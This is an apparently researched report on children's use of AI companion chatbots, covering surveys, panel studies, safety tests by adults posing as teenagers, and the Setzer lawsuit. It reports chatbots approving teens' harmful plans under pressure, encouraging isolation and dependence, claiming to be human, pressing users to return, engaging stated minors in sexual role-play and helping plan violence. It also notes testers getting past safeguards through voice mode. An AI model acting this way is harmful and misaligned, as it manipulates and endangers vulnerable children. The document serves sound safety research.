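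*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied 19 people who believed that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and excluded conversations with no apparent evidence of delusions. The study can show in detail how a conversation goes wrong, but because it selected for such cases, it can't measure how often that happens.

### What children type on their own phones

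The best data on age come from a parental monitoring app, because parents supplied the year of birth. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) analysed what 3,363 American minors typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. These data are still imperfect. The sample includes eight supposed one-year-olds, probably because parents mistyped a date or the family shared a device.

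The researchers grouped the messages into "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. A language model labeled the 42,355 user-app-days by theme, and each could have several themes.

| Theme | Share of user-app-days |
|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool, for example for homework | 62% |
| Violence | 15% |
| Sexual role-play | 15% |
| Other role-play that was neither romantic nor sexual | 9% |
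| Romantic role-play | 8% |
| Talking to it like a friend | 6% |

These figures suggest that the Reddit posts are less typical, since most days involved practical tasks. They also show that sexual role-play among minors is not limited to the few people who describe it online. Violence and romantic or sexual role-play made up a larger share of use among younger children, while older teenagers used AI more as a tool. The younger users may not be typical of their age group, because only about a fifth of 10- to 12-year-olds with the monitoring app used AI apps.

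The shares are based on days rather than children, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of the role-play. Half of the children used AI apps on four days or fewer, but one used them on 247 days. The families in the sample all paid for monitoring and had switched on a special keyboard, which children who knew about it may have avoided for anything private. Several authors work for Aura, which sells the monitoring app and has a commercial interest in parents' concern about what their children type.

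Children typed the most words on days when their chats involved violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. This is rare evidence on engagement among minors whose ages a parent had reported. It is consistent with characters and emotional conversations holding children's attention longer than homework does. But telling a story takes more words than asking a question, and a longer session is more likely to touch on any given theme. The keyboard also recorded only the child's side of the conversation, so Maheux and colleagues couldn't see whether the chatbot had expressed feelings, recalled earlier talks or echoed the child's mood before the longest sessions.

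## Surveys and panel studies

To estimate how many minors use chatbots for company, researchers need to survey a representative sample, because families who pay for a monitoring app and teenagers who write on Reddit about being unable to quit aren't typical. Several organisations have tried this since 2025, and their estimates range from 12% to 72%, largely because they asked about different things.

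### Where the 72% comes from

The most quoted figure comes from a survey for Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that advises against AI companions for anyone under 18. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. They found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

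Before answering, the teenagers read a definition of AI companions as "like digital friends or characters". It named Character.AI and Replika, but also included ChatGPT or Claude if someone used them as companions. One example of such use was chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind", so a boy who had once told ChatGPT about a football match could reasonably have said yes. According to Education Week (2025), Robb wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with tools like ChatGPT, but thought that many would be using companions even if this had inflated the figure.

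Including ChatGPT is reasonable because people do use it for comfort and friendship. But the 72% is the share who have ever tried anything in this broad category, so it is a poor measure of how many have a virtual friend.

Robb and Mann's second figure, that 33% use companions for "social interaction and relationships", also combines very different uses:

| How teenagers use or view AI companions | Share of all teenagers surveyed |
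|---|---|
| Practising conversation or social skills | 18% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Role-play or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| As a friend or best friend | 9% |
| Romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

The survey doesn't support the psychologist Elizabeth Englander's statement, in Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?*, that 33% of teenagers "have relationships or friendships with these chatbots". Teenagers could choose several answers, so the share who chose friendship, romance or both must be between 9% and 17%. The most common answer was practice, which a teenager might do to talk to people more.

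When asked why they used AI companions, 30% of teenage users said that it was entertaining and 28% that they were curious about the technology. Fewer than 10% said that it made them feel less lonely. Most users (80%) spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6% (about 4% of all the teenagers surveyed) spent more time with the companions. Yet in the survey's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the founder of Common Sense Media warns of a generation replacing human contact.

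Robb and Mann also report that 31% of teenagers find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends. They say this figure is based on all 1,060 respondents, but 28% had never used a companion, so some of the answers must have been guesses.

### How the question changes the answer

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Teenagers mostly used them to look things up, do schoolwork or have fun. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation or emotional support.

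Other surveys cover younger children or other countries. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) starts at age nine. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of American students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. The University of Ottawa press release *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* covers schools in Ontario, Canada. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey by the pollster Gallup and Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab that also included young adults.

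| Source | Sample | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Ever using an AI companion, including ChatGPT as one | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Ever having casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | The same teenagers | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
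| University of Ottawa | 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4–12, May 2025–March 2026 | Turning to a chatbot for help with feelings or advice about relationships | 21% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever using AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users |
| OPB, on the JED Foundation's survey | 5,500 American students aged 9–17, published 2026 | Using a chatbot for schoolwork and also as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |
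| Gault, on Gallup's survey | More than 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, published 2026 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

The 37% from Common Sense Media covers only children who use AI. Since 86% of the sample used it, about 32% of all the children surveyed had discussed their feelings or problems with AI. That is still well above Pew's 12%, but the difference doesn't show that such use nearly tripled in six months, because the surveys asked about different things. A teenager who asks ChatGPT how to reply to an angry friend has discussed a personal problem, but may not think of this as getting emotional support.

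The JED Foundation's question is even broader and seems to include a student who asks for help because homework is stressful, which is very different from having a virtual friend. A survey by the Rithm Project, cited in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), found that 18% of American teenagers use AI for "personal and relational support", a figure between the extremes.

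Adults' answers depend heavily on how a question describes chatbot use. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 4% said they used them for companionship. People may dislike the word "companionship", or may see asking for advice as using a tool.

Far more children have tried discussing feelings or problems with AI than do so frequently. In the Common Sense Media survey, 13% of AI users did so at least once a week, and 5% did so daily (about 4% of all the children). When asked whom they would talk to first about such problems, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

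In the survey, 48% of users aged 16 and 17 had discussed feelings with AI, compared with 29% of those aged 9 to 12. In the monitoring data from Maheux and colleagues, however, romantic and sexual role-play made up a larger share of use among younger children than among older ones. These findings can both be true because the survey measured how many children had ever confided in AI, while the monitoring data measured days of use among the relatively few younger children who used AI apps.

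Parents probably underestimate teenagers' chatbot use. About half of the parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used chatbots, compared with 64% of teenagers who said they did. Teenagers may also play down personal uses, especially in a survey that recruited them through their parents.

The Gallup survey suggests that young people in different countries value relationships with AI companions very differently. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles who had one. In most countries, the most common rating was medium. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

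Few of these questions distinguish a character such as Captain Rowan from a general assistant. When Common Sense Media asked children which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT. The surveys therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many minors confide in some kind of AI, but not of how many talk to a chatbot that has a persona, remembers them and expresses feelings.

### The link with loneliness

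Most of these surveys found that young people who use AI for company or support are lonelier or more distressed. In the Ontario study, 57.7% of students who turned to chatbots for emotional reasons met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others.

It was only 26% higher after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, loneliness, students' sense that they mattered to others, and their use of AI for schoolwork. Most of the original gap therefore reflects other differences between the students. But the adjustment could hide a real effect. If chatbots make students lonelier, and loneliness causes emotional problems, comparing equally lonely students removes part of the chatbots' harm from the estimate.

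Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include the summaries at the top of Google's search results, so this result is not specific to companion chatbots. Older children also used AI more, and the percentages are not adjusted for age.

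The type of use seems to matter more than the amount. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on adolescents and young adults, reports that the links with poor mental health are strongest when people use AI to meet social or emotional needs. Using it to learn or find information generally has no such link, and is sometimes associated with better mental health. This is evidence against the idea that any time spent with AI is harmful, but the same pattern would appear if people's mental health affected how they used AI, for example if unhappy people were more likely to turn to it for comfort.

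Asking people how long they have used a chatbot doesn't solve this problem. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that a survey of long-standing users still measures them only once. Some of these surveys found that more attached users were less lonely, perhaps because users whom the chatbot had disappointed had already quit and so weren't surveyed.

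### How a panel study works

A panel study questions the same people several times, so researchers can see which change came first. The usual method is a cross-lagged panel model. In its simplest form, it uses loneliness (L) and chatbot use (C) in September to predict both in January:

L(January) = a × L(September) + b × C(September)

C(January) = c × C(September) + d × L(September)

The numbers a and c measure how much people's loneliness and chatbot use persist from September to January. The numbers b and d are the "cross-lagged" effects. If b is positive, the model predicts that, of two girls who are equally lonely in September, the one who talks to Captain Rowan much more will be lonelier in January. If d is positive, it predicts that, of two girls who use Rowan equally in September, the lonelier one will be using him more by January. Sceptics expect d to be positive and b to be about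 zero. Someone who thinks chatbots cause loneliness expects b to be positive, whatever d is.

These effects are usually small. If researchers measure everything in standard deviations and b is 0.1, a girl whose use is one standard deviation above average will end up a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier than an otherwise identical girl with average use.

A positive b still doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness. If a girl learns in September that her best friend is moving away at Christmas, she might start talking to Rowan at once and become lonelier after the friend leaves. Her chatbot use would come before the loneliness without causing it. In a simple model, lasting differences between people can also look like changes within them. Some people are always lonelier and keener on chatbots than others, so better models compare each person's loneliness and chatbot use with that person's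 usual levels.

The interval between surveys matters too. A chatbot that made someone lonelier for a week would leave little trace in surveys several months apart.

### A year with two thousand adults

Folk and Dunn's panel study of adults, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, reached different conclusions depending on how it measured loneliness. Its 2,149 participants came from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia and averaged 40 years old, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. They could complete up to four surveys, four months apart. Each asked how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking advice on life decisions as well as companionship. Between 26% and 30% had done so at each survey.

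| Measure | Did it predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict a worse score later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes, when connection was low | No |

Both measures support the sceptics' claim that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the single-question measure supports the claim that chatbots then make them lonelier.

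There are three possible explanations for the difference. The broader measure is more stable, so there was less change for chatbot use to predict, and the study could have missed a small effect. The result for the single question could also be a fluke, since one question is a less reliable guide to someone's social life than several. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Finally, feeling emotionally isolated is different from lacking connections, so a chatbot could conceivably affect one without the other.

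Folk and Dunn checked for some outside causes by asking about events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. None of these predicted more chatbot use. A breakup predicted weaker social connection four months later, which suggests that the broader measure can detect a serious change in someone's life. However, only 979 people, fewer than half, completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences.

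The randomised trials avoid the question of whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, but their results on loneliness were mixed and none lasted more than a month. The panel therefore provides useful but inconclusive evidence on longer use by adults.

### Panels of younger people

There is less evidence on minors. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) applied a cross-lagged model to data on adolescents in China. According to Nagata and colleagues' summary, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Distressed adolescents' desire to escape their feelings and their desire for social contact helped explain the first link, as the social compensation hypothesis predicts.

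This study is the sceptics' best evidence from minors, but it is old for this field. The team submitted the paper in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the participants can't have been using anything like today's companions. The study also measured dependence on AI in general, which can include depending on it for homework. A chatbot that expresses affection might have different effects.

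Nagata and colleagues conclude that symptoms predict AI use more consistently than AI use predicts symptoms. They cite only the Chinese panel for this, so the conclusion is less general than it sounds. They also say the relationship may run both ways and most of the research still consists of one-off surveys.

A more recent study of slightly older people, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students three times and found two opposing effects on loneliness. Students who felt more supported by AI were less lonely at the next survey. A student one standard deviation above average in perceived support would be expected to score about 0.9 points lower on the loneliness scale. But these students also became more socially anxious, and socially anxious students later became lonelier. The paper estimates this indirect increase in loneliness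 at 0.038 standard deviations.

If both effects are real, a chatbot could comfort the girl while making her more nervous about talking to classmates, and a study that measured only her loneliness would miss the nervousness. But this study measured how supported by AI students felt, and students who are becoming anxious about people may appreciate a chatbot more. The paper warns against reading these links as causal.

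Maheux has suggested that the relationship may run both ways in minors too. According to OPB, Maheux says preliminary data show that children with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then make their problems worse. This hypothesis is reasonable and common, but the published panel studies of minors don't yet confirm that AI makes these children's problems worse.

Loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other without causing a downward spiral. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in loneliness increases later chatbot use by 0.1 standard deviations, and a rise of one standard deviation in use increases later loneliness by the same amount. The initial rise in loneliness would then add only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations of further loneliness, and on average the effect would die out. It could still be much stronger in a few people, which an average over thousands of participants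 would hide.

### Whether this is another media scare

Huang and colleagues put "technology panic" in their title because adults have often blamed new media, including comics, television and video games, for young people's problems. Each time, a troubled child who spent hours on the new medium seemed to prove that it was harmful. Sceptics think adults are now reacting to chatbots in the same way. Englander, who takes the risks seriously, adds that people overestimate how common online harm is because they hear about it so often. In a preliminary analysis of a 2022 study, only 3% of 642 older teenagers had ever had a significant problem online.

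That is a useful corrective, but the 2022 study was too early to provide much evidence about companions based on modern language models. Teenagers may also not recognise a slow loss of sleep or friends as an "online problem".

The history of media scares is also less reassuring than sceptics suggest. UCSF's *Yes, Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) describes a panel of nearly 12,000 American children, followed for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When children used more social media, their depressive symptoms later increased, but an increase in symptoms did not predict more social media use. The Chinese panel found the opposite for AI, and the sceptics' explanation doesn't fit the social media result. Jason Nagata led both this study and the review of AI research, so the difference can't easily be explained by a researcher always reaching the same conclusion.

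The study compared each child with their own earlier behaviour, which makes it more convincing than a one-off survey. Average social media use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day while depressive symptoms rose by 35%, but these increases are less informative because both could have happened simply as the children got older.

Studies of internet addiction found yet another pattern, in which addiction and mental health problems made each other worse. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* contrasts this with a one-way effect of mental health problems on AI dependence. The earlier alarms about other media therefore don't provide a single precedent for chatbots, which also differ from all these media in giving each user a personal reply.

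JCOTS argues that with social media, scientific evidence alone came too slowly to protect people, partly because companies kept so much information to themselves. This may justify acting on chatbots before the research is complete, but it isn't evidence that they cause the same harm.

If unhappiness leads children to use chatbots, rather than the reverse, the users who confide most will include many who are vulnerable. Companies would still have some responsibility for how their chatbots respond to distress they didn't cause. In Common Sense Media's survey, 16% of children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. Among children who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, 39% said a chatbot had ever told them where to get mental health support. The figure was 48% among those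 who were often or sometimes lonely.

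## Safety tests by researchers posing as minors

Surveys show that some children confide in chatbots, but not how the chatbots answer. Researchers can't ethically test chatbots on children in crisis, so adults pose as teenagers. They open an account with a teenager's date of birth or tell the chatbot they are 14, then send prepared messages or improvise around a backstory. Someone scores the replies against a list of things a chatbot should or shouldn't do. In the newest tests, one language model plays the teenager and another scores the replies, so researchers can run thousands of conversations.

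These tests measure what a chatbot writes, and no child reads it. They can show that a chatbot gives careless responses to users who present as distressed teenagers, but not that using it more or becoming attached to it causes harm.

### Companions and general assistants in an emergency

The comparison that JCOTS quoted comes from *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), published in the medical journal JAMA Network Open. One researcher posed as adolescents dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use, and sent standard messages to 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each.

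| Replies that | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Were fully appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Received the top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The empathy result is surprising because companions are supposed to be empathetic. A character can say its heart sank and still respond badly to what the user just disclosed.

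The researchers analysed these conversations between March and July 2025, so companies have probably replaced many of the models since. Nine of the 15 companions were officially for adults only. Brewster also cautions in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that the team did not compare the chatbots with clinicians, so it is hard to judge the overall quality of the chatbots' advice.

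A larger test of newer products found a similar gap, with one exception. Liao, Lim and colleagues ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each in mid-2026 for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). A language model played six people in suicidal crisis, including a teenage girl and a teenage boy. GPT-5.4 counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as endorsing harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

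Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. However, Grok 4.3, a general assistant, averaged 12.0. These averages include the four adult personas, and one of the three Character.AI characters was deliberately hostile. GPT-5.4 applied the scoring definitions. Six experts reviewed the definitions, but that review did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them.

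Neglected safety work may explain much of the gap between companions and general assistants. Both studies compared whole products, which differ in their models, safety training and crisis filters as well as their personas. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, all ten general assistants had a policy on self-harm content, but only seven of the 15 companions did. Grok, a general assistant, scored almost as badly as the companions, which makes emotional language a less likely explanation for the gap.

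General assistants also did badly in a test about violence. In March 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of 720 replies from ten chatbots, using accounts for 13-year-olds. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, eight of the ten helped to plan violent attacks. Perplexity and Meta AI did worst, helping almost every time.

### Agreement under pressure

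A chatbot can also fail a teenager by agreeing too easily. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to approve six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a 24-year-old teacher. The ten included therapy apps, general assistants told to act as therapists, two therapist characters on Character.AI, and the companions Nomi and Replika.

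Clark reports 19 approvals out of 60 (32%), although both tables in the article add up to 20. Nomi approved five of the six ideas, Replika approved three, and ChatGPT and Gemini each approved one. Of the two Character.AI therapist chatbots, one approved one idea and the other approved three. Clark conducted and scored the conversations alone and does not name the model versions.

Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed 15-year-old's idea of staying in her room for a month and talking only to her AI friends, which accounted for nearly half of all approvals. In the tables, 11 of the other 50 responses were approvals, or 22%. The support for isolation is still significant because critics fear that chatbots will take the place of people. Three chatbots also responded supportively to a veiled reference to suicide, apparently without understanding it, but all ten opposed trying cocaine and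 reacted immediately to explicit mentions of suicide.

Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them for a clear answer. Several chatbots expressed concern before giving in. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such pressure. Twelve clinicians helped design 106 scenarios and 22 scoring criteria, and the team simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots.

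If Captain Rowan suggested that the girl tell her mother how low she felt, the team's software would copy the conversation at that point and continue it twice, once with the girl agreeing and once with her refusing. The two versions would be identical up to her answer, so any difference in Rowan's later replies would come from that answer or from chance.

When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failure rates involving mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and more than 80% of the chatbots got worse. When the teenager turned down outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots became more likely to encourage emotional dependence. Clark's persistence therefore probably produced some of the approvals, though real teenagers also persist.

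The team also ran every conversation with and without a prompt that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. With the prompt, the failure rate across all criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. Even with the prompt, the models failed to respond to self-harm about 75% of the time and to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

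It seems much easier to stop a model from acting like a needy friend than to make it detect a hint. The first result suggests that companies could remove much of this behaviour with little effort. A character's description could just as easily encourage dependence, though Mock and colleagues didn't test that. They also accessed the models through developers' interfaces, which may lack safeguards that companies build into their apps.

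### Fifty hours on Character.AI

Campaign groups have run the best-known tests of character chatbots. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), produced with the Heat Initiative, describes about 50 hours of conversations with 50 Character.AI characters. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and told each character the child's age within the first five minutes. They recorded 669 harmful replies, an average of one every four and a half minutes.

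Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence or harm to the user or others, 58 mental health risks, and 44 racism or hate speech. A paediatrician, Jenny Radesky, helped the researchers categorise them. In some of the manipulative replies, characters claimed to be human, said they had felt abandoned or demanded more of the child's time. When the testers took breaks, many characters sent messages urging them to come back, so the pressure De Freitas and colleagues found at farewells can continue after the user has gone.

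The testers chose characters that would appeal to each child persona and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They spent 15 minutes with each of the 50 characters, then continued with only 26, picked for offering ideas, asking questions and seeming curious about the user. About three-quarters of the testing time therefore went to the most engaging characters. The testers raised sensitive topics first in some conversations, and the characters did in others.

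This makes the groups' figure of "one every five minutes" a poor estimate of what an average child would experience. But steering by a tester doesn't excuse the company when a character continues a sexual scene with someone who has said they are 12. The accounts in this test were registered to minors, and Character.AI had announced safety features "designed especially with teens in mind" in December 2024.

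Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, written with advice from psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, reached a similar conclusion that April. Character.AI refused many prompts from accounts modelled on teenagers, but the testers could still get sexual role-play and dangerous advice. For some testers, switching to voice seemed to remove the safeguards altogether. *AI Companions Decoded*, the group's press release about its tests of companions, adds that teenagers could easily get around age restrictions.

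Common Sense Media rated Character.AI an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the ratings combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and depend on the judgement of staff and advisers. They don't correspond to a particular failure rate.

Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chat for minors. It's hard to tell whether its characters have become safer, because the 2026 tests used different scenarios and scoring from earlier ones. But the results from Liao and colleagues give little reason to think the problem has gone away for teenagers who get around the restriction.

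### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of chatbots for mental health support, another joint project with Stanford psychiatrists, tested four general assistants (ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI) on 13 mental health conditions. It found that their replies to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm had improved significantly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review that draws partly on Common Sense Media's work, reports the same improvement. But the assistants did much worse in long conversations where symptoms emerged gradually, and Common Sense Media still rated them an unacceptable risk for mental health support.

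Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* is a rare comparison of one product over time. The group sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026 and half after. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource.

| Replies to the 201 prompts that included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
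| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The results were mixed. Clinicians judged much of the advice to be sound, and for a fourteen-year-old, encouragement to talk to a parent may matter more than a hotline number. But the share of replies about depression that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder produced an unnecessary crisis resource. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode didn't necessarily cause these differences.

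OpenAI disputes the findings, saying its own, larger data show that under-18s saw more hotline information during this period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both the findings and OpenAI's claim could be true, since the total can rise if more teenagers discuss such problems or if ChatGPT shows hotlines where they aren't needed.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media also disagree about alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour, without triggering an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links their account to the teenager's. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that but did not say how many, so it is unclear how many of the missing alerts the delay could explain.

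Follow-up questions show how hard it is to design a chatbot that neither prolongs a conversation nor abandons the user. In 2025 Common Sense Media criticised assistants for ending replies with questions that kept teenagers talking. After the teen mode launched, the share of ChatGPT's crisis replies that contained a question fell from nearly all to 13%. Common Sense Media criticised that too, because some of the missing questions had checked whether the teenager was in danger. ChatGPT still used open-ended statements such as "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

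The group also sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up. ChatGPT refused all romantic and sexual role-play, but it named a favourite colour and described simulated fears, although under OpenAI's rules it should not suggest to minors that it has personal feelings. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", before and after the launch. It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when the problem was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT.

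### Benchmarks and filters

Researchers have also built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases for comparing systems. Mock and colleagues list six earlier benchmarks that include minors, only two of which score whole conversations. On *SproutBench* (2025), one of the other four, the top score went to the smallest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and a version ten times the size scored about the same. Scores on such a benchmark are weak evidence about the products that teenagers use now.

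Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, tested the filters that companies use to catch harmful messages. Their benchmark has 12,449 short exchanges labelled for risks such as grooming and emotional overreliance. About a third come from the 344 conversations that young people had donated to the team, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers scored each filter with a measure called F1:

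F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are risky, and recall is the share of risky exchanges that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1. Existing filters scored from 0.09 (OpenAI's moderation tool) to 0.73, and the team's own filter, YouthSafe, scored 0.88.

The comparison favours YouthSafe, because the team trained it on exchanges from the same collection and with the same definitions of risk. Most existing filters screen for overt harms such as hate speech and violence. They may let through a message in which Captain Rowan tells the girl that nobody else understands her, because it contains no forbidden words. A filter therefore needs to screen for manipulation specifically, and YouthSafe suggests this is technically possible.

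### From test results to children's experiences

Failure rates depend heavily on the scenarios testers choose. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), 15.2% of Replika's replies to simulated vulnerable users were harmful, but the figure reached 62.5% in one scenario involving an eating disorder.

Campaign groups have a reason to choose difficult scenarios, since alarming results help their cause. Common Sense Media also takes money from makers of some of the products it tests, which could bias it in the other direction, although it says it has full editorial independence. It expects chatbots to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. That is reasonable when missing one could be fatal, but a product can fall well below 95% and still respond properly most of the time.

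To estimate how often children encounter a harmful reply, one also has to know how often the situation arises. Suppose a chatbot mishandles three-quarters of conversations that mention self-harm, and such conversations make up 0.75% of the total, as they did in the chats that users posted on Reddit. The share of all conversations that go wrong in this way would be

0.75 × 0.0075 ≈ 0.0056

That is about one conversation in 180, or 5,600 in every million. Most children would never see such a reply, but those who did would be the ones who most needed a good one.

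The tests could also understate some risks. Most use new accounts and last no more than an hour, so they barely cover how a character uses months of stored memories. An adult following a script also has no attachment to the character and can stop chatting when the test ends.

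## Deaths, lawsuits and company documents

Lawsuits involve real children who talked to characters for months, which those tests do not cover. They also make some company records public. But much of what the lawsuits contain is allegation, and the best-known cases settled before a jury could decide whether a chatbot had caused a child's death.

### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had recently rehired both men and licensed the company's model.

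Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) alleges that Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after his fourteenth birthday. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. By June he was spending more time alone in his room and had quit a school basketball team. He later fell asleep in class, arrived late because he couldn't wake up, and spent his snack money on a $9.99 monthly subscription. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for old devices to use instead. A therapist who saw him five times in late 2023 diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know that he used Character.AI, and recommended that he spend less time on social media.

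If this account is accurate, Sewell was emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but that doesn't establish that it made him ill. The whole sequence of events depends on when he started using it, and the complaint gives that date "on information and belief", which means the person suing believes it but doesn't know it first-hand.

The messages are stronger evidence. According to the complaint, characters had sexual conversations with Sewell even though he had mentioned his age. The Daenerys character told him she loved him and kept bringing up suicide after he had first mentioned it. In their last exchange, he asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the character replied, "please do my sweet king".

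In hindsight, that reply reads as encouragement to die. But the model may have been continuing a love scene, since "come home" is harmless in most stories, and in Clark's tests some chatbots also missed a veiled reference to suicide. That would not excuse the reply, because Sewell had already written openly about suicide to the same character, and software that kept track of this could have treated the phrase as a warning.

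Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and some of Sewell's chats are labelled "edited", so Garcia can't tell what the model originally wrote there. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the company regards his messages from the minutes before his death as trade secrets. Her lawyers have reviewed them, but she has not been allowed to.

### A design that seems human

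In her lawsuit, Garcia blames the product's design as well as particular messages. According to her complaint, the company advertised "AIs that feel alive" that could "hear you, understand you, and remember you". Characters stammered and wrote "Uhm", and many insisted that they were real people. While users waited for a reply, the screen showed three dots, as if someone were typing. Until about July 2024, months after Sewell's death, the company rated the app as suitable for children aged 12 and over.

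In her testimony, Garcia also described sycophancy that "constantly mirrors and validates their emotions" and a memory that captures a psychiatric profile of each child. She said that companies had intentionally designed these features to hook children. She cites ParentsTogether Action's test for this, but the test recorded the characters' replies, not the company's intentions.

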